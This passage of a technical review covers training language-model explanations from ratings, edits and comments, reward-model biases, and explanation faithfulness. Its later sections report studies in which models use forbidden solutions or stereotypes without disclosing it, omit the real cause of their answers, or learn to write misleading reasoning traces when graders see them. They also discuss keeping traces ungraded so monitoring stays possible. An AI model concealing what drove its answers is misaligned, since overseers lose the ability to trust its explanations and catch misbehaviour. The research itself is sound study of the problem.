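| Qwen3 8B with SPINRec, after DPO | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The Ministral explanations matched the important films better mainly because they matched almost all films better. For example, "Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" covers much of many people's viewing history. The Qwen explanations became more specific to the important films but read worse.

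Other researchers reward explanations for their usefulness. In *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), the preferred explanations make a system's decision easier to infer. GEN-U, the reward Joshi and colleagues used, has a similar aim. The paper tests PPO, DPO and KTO, which suits yes-or-no ratings because it learns from outputs labelled good or bad individually.

Preferences can also come from tests of the model being explained. This is useful because, as *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out, reward models and human judges have only the text of an explanation, which doesn't show whether it is faithful. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains why a reward model scored one response above another. It changes the responses, checks how the scores change, and uses DPO to favour the explanations that these tests support. Such preferences don't necessarily make explanations more pleasing. In a small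 check by Admoni and colleagues, three people rated explanations from models trained on their attribution-based preferences at 2.88 out of 3 for plausibility, compared with 2.92 before training.

### Biases in reward models

A reward model can score one explanation higher than another for reasons unrelated to content, and training then strengthens that bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. These models score answers of all kinds, but developers often start from such models, and the same biases can easily affect how explanations are scored.

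Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with the same correct solution padded to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution higher equally often at either length. The oldest of the five models did no better than chance at the normal lengths but usually scored the padded solution higher, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove the old bias from the training data had gone too far.

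The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, accuracy at choosing them over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. A cautious wrong answer should score above a confident wrong one, but all five models scored the confident version higher. This bias could harm explanations, since a reward model might score the false sentence "A race track is never in someone's yard" above the race-track sentence hedged with "usually".

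Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user, were sensitive to the order of answers, and preferred the writing styles of particular language models. If a developer trains on explanations from several models, this last bias may lead the reward model to favour one model's style even when another's explanations are better.

They corrected some of the biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each new activation h before the model calculated its reward:

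h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for agreement with the user or for writing style, which apparently don't correspond to a single direction.

A developer can run the same kind of test on explanations before training, by taking explanations of one fixed label and making three versions of each without changing the reasons: one with padding, one with a hedge and one in another model's style. If the reward changes as much as it does between a good explanation and a bad one, training will probably change the explanations' style more than their reasons.

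## Training on corrections and written comments

A rating shows how much someone liked an explanation, but not what was wrong with it. To find out, a developer can let people edit the explanation, comment on it, or state a fact for the system to store. Suppose a model labels the dog pair "neutral" and explains, "The track could be in the dog's own yard." The same objection can take all three forms:

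| Form | What the person writes | Record it leaves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", with the label changed to "contradiction" | The input, the old label and explanation, and the new ones | The developer trains on the new text |
| Comment | "That would be a very unusual yard" | The input, the old label and explanation, and the comment | A model revises the output, and the developer trains on the revision |
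| Stored fact | "Race tracks are rarely in people's yards" | One sentence, indexed by its own words or by the question | The system retrieves the sentence for similar inputs, without any training |

Edits are the easiest feedback to train on, but people have to be able to change the label as well as the explanation. Otherwise, if the model wrongly predicts "neutral", a corrected explanation would pair that label with a reason for "contradiction".

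When the model's label is already right, a person's edit to the explanation makes a precise preference pair, with the edited version preferred and the original rejected. For example, someone might change "never" to "not usually" in "A race track is never in someone's yard". The opening words "A race track is" have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel in the DPO loss, and training concentrates on the change and the words after it. Fine-tuning on the edited sentence alone spreads the loss over all nine words, although seven of them were in the original.

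### What people offer without prompting

People rarely volunteer corrections as complete as those in the table. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 12 people checked a model's predictions of whether someone earned more than $80,000. The model explained each prediction with a bar chart of its most influential features, such as occupation and marital status, and people could add optional comments. They wrote 258 comments over 480 predictions, but 45% had too little detail to use, often just agreeing or disagreeing. The other 142 comments were usable, or about one for every three or four predictions.

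Of these, 81 were requests to give a feature more or less weight, and 28 were requests to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. Only 10 were about how features combine, as in "hours per week not so important in farming, fishing".

Ghai and colleagues describe this feedback as incremental, incomplete and imprecise. Some participants repeatedly adjusted the same feature as the model changed. The median participant commented on one feature, and only one participant suggested a feature that wasn't in the chart. Requests such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less" gave a direction but no amount.

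The explanations in this study were charts, but people probably respond to written explanations in much the same way, objecting to reasons they see and overlooking missing ones.

Explanations also influenced the people asked to correct them. Participants who had done badly on practice questions accepted wrong predictions more often when they also saw an explanation, while those who had done well accepted them less often. The groups were small, so this result is tentative, but it suggests collecting corrections from people who know the task, and perhaps having them answer before they see the model's explanation.

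Asking people for a reason may produce fuller comments. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers rated a search system's answers to questions about Covid-19 and wrote a reason for every rating. The resulting dataset, FeedbackQA, has about 9,000 pieces of feedback. The reasons concern the quality of an answer, not why a model chose it, but they show what people write when a comment is compulsory. In a sample of 100, the reasons for bad ratings often identified what was irrelevant or missing. A developer can encourage such detail by asking whether anything is missing and whether the label is right, instead of providing an empty box.

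### Turning comments into corrected explanations

A comment such as "That would be a very unusual yard" contains no replacement text, so a person or a model has to write some. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, trained a second model to do this. Their system, MERCURIE, has these steps:

1. The original model, M, generates an explanation ỹ for an input x.
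2. A person writes a comment, I, on what is wrong with ỹ.
3. A person also writes the corrected explanation, y.
4. The developer stores (x, I, ỹ, y) and repeats the process for other inputs.
5. The developer trains a corrector, G, to produce y from x, I and ỹ.
6. In use, M explains a new input, a person comments, and G revises the explanation until the person has no more comments.

For the dog pair, ỹ is the sentence about the dog's own yard, I is the remark about unusual yards, and y is the race-track sentence. Training changes only G, so M will keep making the same mistake, and someone will have to give G a comment each time to fix it.

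The experiment used much less human feedback than these steps suggest. The task was to decide whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, as "waves are bigger" strengthens the hypothesis that the ocean is making rocks smaller. The explanations were graphs of events that help or hurt one another. Two people checked 100 graphs and found that 70 of them repeated the same event in different places. Spotting the repeats was hard work, so the researchers wrote a rule that detected overlapping words and generated the comments automatically.

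They also found it impractical to correct the graphs by hand, so they used a second graph generator that also received the answer. When M's graph had repeated events and the second generator's graph had none, they kept the second graph as the correction. With these comments and corrections, G reduced the average number of repeated events per graph from 2.11 to 1.25. The share of graphs with any repeats, the fault that the comments described, fell from 73.3% to 47.6%. A model can therefore learn to act on one kind of comment, but comments written by people would be more varied and less precise.

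Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used real comments, although on summaries of Reddit posts and not on explanations. Annotators described the most important fault in a model's summary. A GPT-3 model received the post c, the summary x₀ and the comment f, and wrote five revisions. The same model then judged whether each revision, x₁, had followed the comment, with the score

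R = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The researchers fine-tuned another GPT-3 model on the highest-scoring revision, x₁*, with the loss −log π(x₁* | c). Neither the comment nor the original summary appears in this loss, so a comment affects training only if the revision incorporates it.

| Version | Preferred to the original summary | Fixes the main fault in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
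| Revision with the comment, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Much of the improvement came from having the model try again, since revisions made without the comment beat the original 59.4% of the time. The comment helped mainly with the specific fault it described, and even the selected revisions left that fault in place 43% of the time. The model was also poor at selecting among its revisions. Its choice beat a random one 56% of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time.

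In a simpler test, the largest GPT-3 model correctly removed the requested words from a sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Current models are much better at following instructions, so comments would probably work more often now. A developer should still check the revisions before training on them.

### Storing corrections for later use

A system can also use a correction without training by storing it as text and adding it to later inputs. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a question-answering system that stores facts. For each possible answer, TeachMe generates a few statements that together imply the answer, then checks whether it accepts each statement as true. It chooses the answer with the highest-scoring set of statements, so a false statement can lead to a wrong answer.

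In one example, the system answered that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that pennies are made of copper. The system gave the same answer, but now explained that magnets can attract copper. The user marked that as false, and the system changed its answer. It stored both corrections and used one of them to answer correctly when asked about a copper pan. The first correction exposed a second error that wasn't in the original explanation, so it is worthwhile to let people correct an explanation more than once.

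For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with it. It adds them to the input and tries an explanation that begins with each one.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored users' comments about what a question means. GPT-3 wrote its interpretation of each question before the answer. When asked for a word similar to "good", it interpreted this as a word that sounds similar and answered "wood". The user could reply that "similar to" refers to meaning, and the system would attach this comment to later questions with similar wording. Users can make such a correction without knowing the right answer, so it suits people who are using the system to find that answer.

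Simulated users made these corrections in the experiments. On questions about word relations, the share that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. The share was 80% when the prompt was filled with the most recent comments rather than ones chosen for relevance.

Stored corrections are easier to inspect and delete than changes to a model's weights. But they can conflict, or come from someone who is mistaken or malicious. Madaan and colleagues suggest using the memory between rounds of retraining. At the next round, the developer can fine-tune the new version on the stored corrections.

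### Whether the prediction changes

Correcting an explanation may not change the label, especially in a predict-then-explain model, where training on the correction can affect later labels only through shared weights. Adding the correction to the input lets it affect labels more directly, but the effect can still be small.

In the MERCURIE experiment, the researchers trained separate classifiers with and without the graphs in their input. Average accuracy was 82.03% with no graph, 82.53% with the uncorrected graph and 83.26% with the corrected one. Correcting the graphs therefore added 0.73 points, and the paper's headline gain of 1.2 points also includes the benefit of having a graph at all. The paper claims a gain of at least 1.2 points in each of three domains, but its table shows 1.0 in one of them. Some of the 0.73 points may come from hints about the answers rather than from removing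 repeats, because the generator that supplied the corrected graphs had seen the answers and G may have learned to include such hints.

The MemPrompt results depended on the task. For the word questions, the researchers noticed that GPT-3 almost always answered correctly once it had interpreted the question correctly. In the moral judgement task, a user might point out that a question about running a blender at 3 a.m. concerns harm, not authority. The correlation between correct interpretations and correct judgements on this task was only 0.36. Identifying harm as the issue does not determine how bad the harm is.

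TeachMe's answers depend on its explanations by design, but after a correction it sometimes reached the right answer without using the correction properly. In a test with real users, about 20% of the newly correct answers had bad explanations that happened to score highest. A developer should therefore rerun the model after a correction and record both the label and the explanation. If only the explanation changes, the correction has probably improved the wording without fixing the prediction.

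### Whether the correction applies to other inputs

The test with real users also measured whether corrections help with new questions. Eight of the researchers' colleagues each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. The system's accuracy on 26 other questions then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

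These test questions favoured the system. The researchers had chosen five facts that TeachMe struggled with, and every teaching and test question depended on one of them. The result shows that correcting a fact can help with other questions that need it, but not that teaching improves the system more broadly.

A larger simulation on the OBQA science questions gave a smaller gain. The simulated user supplied a relevant fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, and test accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The same model scored 75.2% when it answered without generating explanations, so the explanations and corrections together added 1.8 points.

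Retrieval was the main obstacle. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the remaining errors and found that the necessary fact was in memory but not retrieved in 27 of them, and missing from memory in 12. Retrieving irrelevant facts could also cause errors. One user had taught the system that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. The system retrieved this fact for a question about which animal uses gills, which changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

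The stored fact about race tracks could cause the same problem. It would help with the premise "A greyhound runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A greyhound is in its yard". But the system might also retrieve it for "A man listens to a track on his phone" and "A man is in his yard", and wrongly label that pair a contradiction. Inputs can also need the same correction without sharing any words. In the MemPrompt study, falsifying a time sheet and lying to one's parents about studying both counted as lying to authority, and standard retrieval methods had trouble matching such cases. Before relying on a stored correction, a developer should test it on differently worded inputs that need it and on inputs that only share its words.

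Training on feedback removes the need to retrieve it later, and what the model learns can also help with other search systems and sources. Li and colleagues trained a model on FeedbackQA to rescore a search system's answers. Accuracy rose from 64.75% to 66.59%, and the same model improved a stronger search system from 67.42% to 69.12%. It also helped on questions from Canadian sources, for which the researchers had collected no feedback (81.49% to 83.74%). But rescoring made the original system less accurate on questions from the World Health Organization (81.19% to 77.05%), even though the training data included feedback on questions from that source. Accuracy can therefore fall on one kind of input even when the average rises.

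### When an edit is worth its cost

The accuracy gains on FeedbackQA came from the ratings alone. Li and colleagues also trained a version that wrote a reason before predicting the rating, and it did slightly worse on the validation data (68.68% against 68.91% with the original search system, and 69.86% against 70.70% with the stronger one). They suggest that learning to write reasons is harder with so little data. A developer who only wants to choose between existing answers may gain little from paying for written reasons.

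The reasons were more useful to readers. People judging 60 answers matched the original rating 69% of the time without a reason, 82% with a generated one and 88% with a human one. However, many of the reasons explicitly describe the answer as excellent or irrelevant, so readers could often infer the rating from the wording, much as an observer can infer a label from an explanation that reveals it.

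Scheurer and colleagues found that annotators took 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to comment on one and 195.5 seconds to write their own. Annotators could make about three comparisons in the time it took to write one comment, and commenting was only 13 seconds faster than writing a summary.

The rewrites were also more likely to avoid the fault that the annotator had described, at 74.0% against 57.4% for the selected revisions. Dividing time by success rate gives the cost of each fixed fault:

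comment: 182.5 / 0.574 = 318 seconds

rewrite: 195.5 / 0.740 = 264 seconds

Explanations are usually short, so a developer may as well ask for an edited version instead of a comment. Comments make more sense for long reasoning, where pointing out a bad step is much quicker than rewriting everything after it.

Revisions weren't clearly better for training than human summaries, though. With 5,000 examples, the model trained on revisions produced summaries that people preferred to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on human summaries. The difference is small next to the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure, but the revisions were at least as useful. They were closer to what the model would write itself, which may have made them easier to learn from.

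The quality of the comments also matters. With only 100 crowd-written comments, the trained model did worse than the GPT-3 model that had written the original summaries. In an earlier version of the work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model trained on 100 comments did better than GPT-3. The researchers wrote those comments themselves and often said what the new summary should include.

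Combining comments with comparisons also produced better summaries than using either alone. The researchers generated 64 summaries with the model trained on revisions and picked one using a reward model trained on comparisons. People preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time.

Edits are most valuable when none of the model's explanations is good enough to choose. In the filtering study described earlier, for nearly half of the SNLI items, none of the five explanations was acceptable to all three raters, and more ratings wouldn't have produced a better one. A developer can collect quick yes-or-no verdicts first and ask for edits only where people reject every candidate. The TeachMe simulation supports this selective approach. Correcting only the questions the system got wrong, between a quarter and a third of the total, brought accuracy to within about a point of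 what the system achieved when given a fact for every question.

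## Why explanations that people approve can misdescribe the model

Raters can approve the race-track sentence even when the classifier relied on the word "eight", as the first section explained. Training on such ratings could make explanations less faithful, by this argument:

1. Raters see the input, the label and the explanation, but not what drove the prediction.
2. Models that reach a label for different reasons can write the same explanation.
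3. Ratings therefore can't favour a true account over a false one that sounds better.
4. Training on the ratings makes the better-sounding account more likely.

The reward, r(x, y, e), doesn't depend on what caused the prediction. A classifier that relies on "eight" and one that relies on "track" and "yard" get the same reward for the race-track sentence, although that sentence is true of only one of them.

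The formula for the best explainer under a KL penalty shows how strongly training can favour the better-sounding account. For two explanations e₁ and e₂ of the same label,

π*(e₂) / π*(e₁) = (π₀(e₂) / π₀(e₁)) × exp((r₂ − r₁) / β)

Let e₁ be the true account, "Premises with numbers in them usually go with contradictions", and e₂ the race-track sentence. Suppose the starting model writes e₁ 99 times as often as e₂, raters' preferences give e₂ a reward 1 point higher, and β is 0.1. The exponential is about 22,000, so the best explainer writes the race-track sentence about 222 times as often as the true account. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

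Raters can still spot some faulty explanations, such as one that supports a label other than the predicted one or cites a word missing from the input. When several explanations fit the input and the label equally well, raters can't tell which is true. Ratings do harm only when the most convincing reason isn't the true one, so the amount of harm depends on how often that happens.

### Convincing reasons for answers the model didn't give

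Raters accepted GPT-3's explanations of gold labels about as often when GPT-3 would have given a different answer as when it would have given the gold label. An appendix to the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues reports the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, separately for correct and incorrect GPT-3 predictions.

| | CommonsenseQA, predicted correctly | CommonsenseQA, predicted wrongly | SNLI, predicted correctly | SNLI, predicted wrongly |
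|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 127 | 123 | 115 | 135 |
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supports the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Adds new information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

A score of 0.5 means that about three-quarters of the verdicts were favourable. On CommonsenseQA, raters found that explanations supported the label less well when GPT-3 would have chosen another answer, but overall acceptability was no different. On SNLI, explanations scored slightly higher for answers GPT-3 would not have given. A developer couldn't have used any of these scores to tell which answers were GPT-3's own.

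This result isn't direct evidence of unfaithfulness, because GPT-3 was explaining labels the researchers had supplied. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model may have enough information about several answer options to produce a reasonable argument for each, and that their method of extracting predictions may not have revealed its best answer. They still advised against using its explanations in real products until someone understood the result better.

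Later work found the same problem when models explained their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added features to prompts that biased models towards particular answers. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that the models could produce persuasive explanations that left out the real influence. It also describes a study by Matton and colleagues in which models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The models consistently favoured women and cited their qualifications, never their gender. They still favoured women when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders.

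A rater who saw only one of those decisions would find a qualified candidate and an explanation listing her qualifications. The rater would have to compare the answers before and after the swap to notice the fault.

### When the reward favours an omission

These studies show that an explanation can leave out the real reason, but they don't test the effect of feedback. *Truthful or Fabricated?*, by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, tests whether feedback makes such omissions more likely, using two tasks where the prompt contains a cue and tells the model not to use it.

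In the maths task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt includes a "math book" of problems and solutions, including the one for the problem being asked, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the pronoun task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill the gap in a sentence such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service", with an instruction to avoid stereotypes about who does which job. For comparison, the researchers remove the cue by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

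They first checked what a reward model would favour. For each of 200 maths problems, a larger model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer with an admission that it had used the solutions, and a correct answer without one. Without the instruction, the reward model gave both correct answers high scores. With the instruction, it gave the answer with the admission a lower score but still scored the other correct answer highly. The reward model could penalise a disclosed breach of the instruction but couldn't detect an undisclosed one.

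They then had the 8-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each prompt and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to pick one. Another language model judged whether each response mentioned using the cue.

| | Maths: correct | Maths: admits using the solutions | Pronouns: stereotyped | Pronouns: admits using a stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no cue | 57.7% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
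| One response, with the cue | 74.7% | 2.2% | 56.9% | 22.9% |
| Best of 16, no cue | 78.2% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 8.1% |
| Best of 16, with the cue | 93.3% | 1.2% | 73.1% | 32.6% |

In the maths task, picking the best of 16 responses raised accuracy with the cue from 74.7% to 93.3%, while admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The accuracy rise alone doesn't show that the chosen responses relied more on the solutions, so these changes may not mean that concealment grew. Accuracy rose even more without the cue, from 57.7% to 78.2%, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 17.0 points to 15.1.

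The accuracy gain from the solution may have shrunk because there was less room for improvement. With one response, the solution closed 40% of the gap between accuracy without it and a perfect score (17.0/42.3). With the best of 16 responses, it closed 69% (15.1/21.8). Reliance on the solution increased by that measure, though a developer could reasonably use either one. The drop in responses that acknowledged using the solution is also weak evidence, since it amounts to two or three responses across 254 test problems. There is clearer evidence that the forbidden solutions helped the model a great deal and that its responses almost never acknowledged using them, with or without selection by the reward model.

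The pronoun task gives better evidence that the reward model favored answers that used the cue. The share of stereotyped answers rose by 16.2 points when the occupation was present but only by 1 point when it wasn't. But admissions also rose, from 22.9% to 32.6%, so some of the extra stereotyping was acknowledged. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward model, stereotyped answers rose to 67.3% while admissions fell slightly, to 20.8%.

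### Training on the reward

Overall rates can't show whether the explanations that don't mention using the cue are the ones for answers that depended on it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also counted individual unfaithful explanations. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gives the answer that the cue favours, gives a different answer when the cue is removed, and doesn't mention using the cue in its explanation.

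Some answers will change by chance, which inflates the count of unfaithful explanations. When the researchers took the model's single most likely response to each maths problem, 24.4% of explanations counted as unfaithful, but having the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. For at least 6.3% of the problems, the model must therefore have been right only without the solution. Taking the majority answer from 16 responses reduces this noise and lowers the minimum to 1.2%, so the table below uses majority answers.

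To train the model, the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and used DPO.

| Training | Unfaithful, maths | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Preferences from the smaller reward model | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Preferences from the larger reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |

With the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations rose from about 70 to 99 of the 254 maths problems, and from about 40 to 82 of the 315 pronoun sentences. With the smaller one, they rose only in the maths task. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but the size of the effect depends on the reward model and the task.

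The true figures for unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task may be higher. When the researchers checked 100 responses by hand, the language model used to identify admissions had an F1 score of 0.90 in the maths task but only 0.65 in the pronoun task. Most of its errors in the pronoun task were false positives, each of which can hide an unfaithful explanation.

The experiment used reward models instead of people. Human raters would face the same difficulty, since they also see only the text, but they might penalise an admission less, or even reward it. The tasks were also designed so that an honest account would reveal a broken rule. In ordinary explanations, such as those for the dog pair, a true account may be rated lower simply because it sounds like a poor reason.

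### Warning the reward model

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model some of the missing information. For each response, they generate another response to the same prompt with the cue removed. If the answer changes, then before scoring the original response they add a sentence stating that the model used the solutions or relied on a stereotype. The reward model can then penalise responses that broke the instruction without disclosing it. The added sentence is only for scoring and isn't part of the explanation the model learns to write.

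They tried two rules for adding the warning. The broad rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The narrow rule also requires that the cue favour the original answer and not the new one, which excludes some changes unrelated to the cue.

In the best-of-16 test with the larger reward model, the narrow rule lowered maths accuracy from 93.3% to 87.4%. Accuracy without the cue was 78.2%, so the warning removed

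(93.3 − 87.4) / (93.3 − 78.2) = 39%

of the advantage from the forbidden solutions. For pronouns, it removed 65% of the cue's effect. The broad rule removed only 9% and 25%. With the smaller reward model, the figures for the narrow rule were 59% for maths and slightly over 100% for pronouns, where stereotyped answers ended up just below the rate without the cue.

Warnings also helped when the researchers used the scores for DPO. These are again the shares of unfaithful explanations among majority answers.

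| Reward model and task | No warning | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, maths | 35.8% | 33.5% | 29.9% |
| Larger, maths | 39.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Smaller, pronouns | 12.4% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Larger, pronouns | 26.0% | 11.1% | 15.2% |

All eight figures are lower with a warning than without one. Six of the eight comparisons based on single responses also improved. For pronouns, three of the four figures with a warning are also below the 12.7% that the model scored before any preference training, so in those cases it ended up more faithful than it started. For maths, even the best result, 29.9%, is above the starting figure of 27.6%, so the warnings undid only some of the harm from training.

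The remedy also works more by discouraging use of the cue than by encouraging disclosure. In the best-of-16 test, the narrow rule hardly changed the rate of disclosure (from 1.2% to 1.5% for maths, and from 32.6% to 31.1% for pronouns). This is fine if the model shouldn't use the cue at all. If the model may use the cue but should say so, a warning that it used the cue is not grounds for a lower score, and the developer would have to reward the disclosure itself.

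The developer also has to know which cue to remove. A warning about "eight" is possible only if someone suspects that the classifier depends on numbers and tests the dog pair without that word. Each check requires at least one more response, and a single response can differ by chance.

### Evidence that preference training can help

McMillan and colleagues expected preference training to make explanations less faithful but found higher faithfulness scores afterward. They compared Llama models before and after instruction tuning, which often includes training on human preferences, using 20 medical exam questions. To measure faithfulness, they changed concepts in the questions, such as symptoms, and checked whether the concepts that most affected the answer were the ones the explanation treated as important. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The ranges are 90%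 confidence intervals.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.084 (−0.206 to 0.377) | 0.217 (−0.066 to 0.510) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.019 (−0.269 to 0.312) | 0.286 (−0.010 to 0.585) |

The intervals overlap heavily and all include zero, so the improvement may be due to chance. McMillan and colleagues also note that the untuned models wrote longer, more confusing explanations and changed their answers more erratically when the questions changed. The tuned models may have scored higher partly because they followed instructions better. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the other steps in instruction tuning.

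The result is still plausible. A doctor reading an explanation wants it to mention the symptoms that matter, and if those symptoms also drive the model's answer, preference training does not reward leaving them out. By contrast, in Ferreira and colleagues' tasks, the reward model penalised the true explanation. The two findings are compatible if preference training makes explanations less accurate mainly when the true reason is embarrassing, forbidden or unconvincing.

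In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a cue in the prompt and looked at cases where it influenced the model's answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases and left it out in the rest, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described it in only 7%. A further experiment suggested that reward models make responses less faithful, which may partly explain the gap. Reinforcement learning in itself doesn't seem to make responses less faithful, since reasoning models are trained with it too.

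Rewarding correct answers doesn't check the reasoning either. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) tests reasoning by cutting it off before the end and having other models continue it. They sometimes reach different conclusions, which suggests the partial reasoning didn't clearly lead to the original answer. The paper also found that training for faithfulness alone made answers less accurate, so developers may have to give up some accuracy for more faithful explanations.

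Preference training can also improve faithfulness if the preferences are based on something other than the explanation's text. Admoni and colleagues, for example, chose the winning explanations by comparing what influenced each explanation with what influenced the answer. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, raised faithfulness scores from near zero to as high as 0.664 by using such a score as the reward. However, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so researchers train on substitutes that score better in tests.

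### Keeping graders away from reasoning traces

This matters for safety because developers monitor reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its trace that it intends to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. If a grader penalises such statements, training may remove them without stopping the cheating. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) similarly found that using a language model to monitor traces during training could lead the trained model to fabricate its reasoning.

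On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that address this risk. They recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies deploy the finished models.

The rule is easy to break by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces during some training of models it had released. OpenAI's post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, warns that rewards based on the trace (the "CoT", or chain of thought) may teach models to write misleading ones. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* describes the amount of grading as limited and says the company fixed the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the traces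 had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review, mostly agrees with the analysis. OpenAI's finding doesn't contradict the maths and pronoun results, because those came from tasks designed to penalise honest reasoning, and the reward models scored the reasoning as part of the response.

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't leave it out of training. With z for the trace, the update follows the average of

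r(x, y, e) · ∇[log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z) + log π(e | x, z, y)]

The first term in the brackets makes a trace more likely if a highly rated response follows it. But z isn't an input to the reward, so two traces that lead to the same response get the same reward, and making one of them look better doesn't directly raise it. The rater does read the explanation e, so making e look better can raise the reward directly.

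This suggests treating ratings of explanations shown to users as feedback on the text, not as evidence of the model's reasons. Raters have to read these explanations to judge whether they are clear, true and relevant, so developers can't hide them, but developers can keep the trace from influencing the ratings. If a product displays the trace beside the answer, a user's thumbs-up may depend partly on the trace, and training on that rating would grade the trace even if no automated grader saw it. To avoid this, a developer could collect ratings from a version that hides the trace, or train only on ratings given when the trace was hidden.

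An ungraded trace can also help developers check the explanation. If the model writes in its trace for the dog pair that the number points to a contradiction, but writes about race tracks in its response, developers have a good reason to test the model without "eight". They should use the mismatch only for evaluation, because rewarding agreement between the trace and the response would make the trace part of the reward again. The model could then score well by writing about race tracks in both.

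A chain-of-thought trace that matches the explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful either. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it examined treated traces as a way to interpret models, and it recommended against relying on traces without further verification.

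## Checking explanations against the model's behaviour

A developer who suspects that the word "eight" affects a prediction can run the model with and without it. Suppose the model labels the dog pair neutral when the premise is "A white race dog runs on the track", but switches to contradiction when the developer adds "wearing the number eight". If the model's explanation for the new label is that race tracks are not usually in yards, it omits the phrase that changed the prediction, even if it sounds good to a rater.

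### The original counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test explanations by inserting a word or short phrase into an input and running the model again. If the predicted label changes but the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the label, but the explanation was still about height.

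Most inserted words don't change the label, so the researchers had to search for ones that do. They tried random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a T5 model, called the editor, to suggest words that suit a different label. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions. The table shows the results on e-SNLI for a model that explains the label it has predicted.

| How the researchers searched | Label changed | Explanation omitted the insertion, among changed labels | Unfaithful explanation found, among all inputs |
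|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 37.2% | 54.9% | 20.4% |
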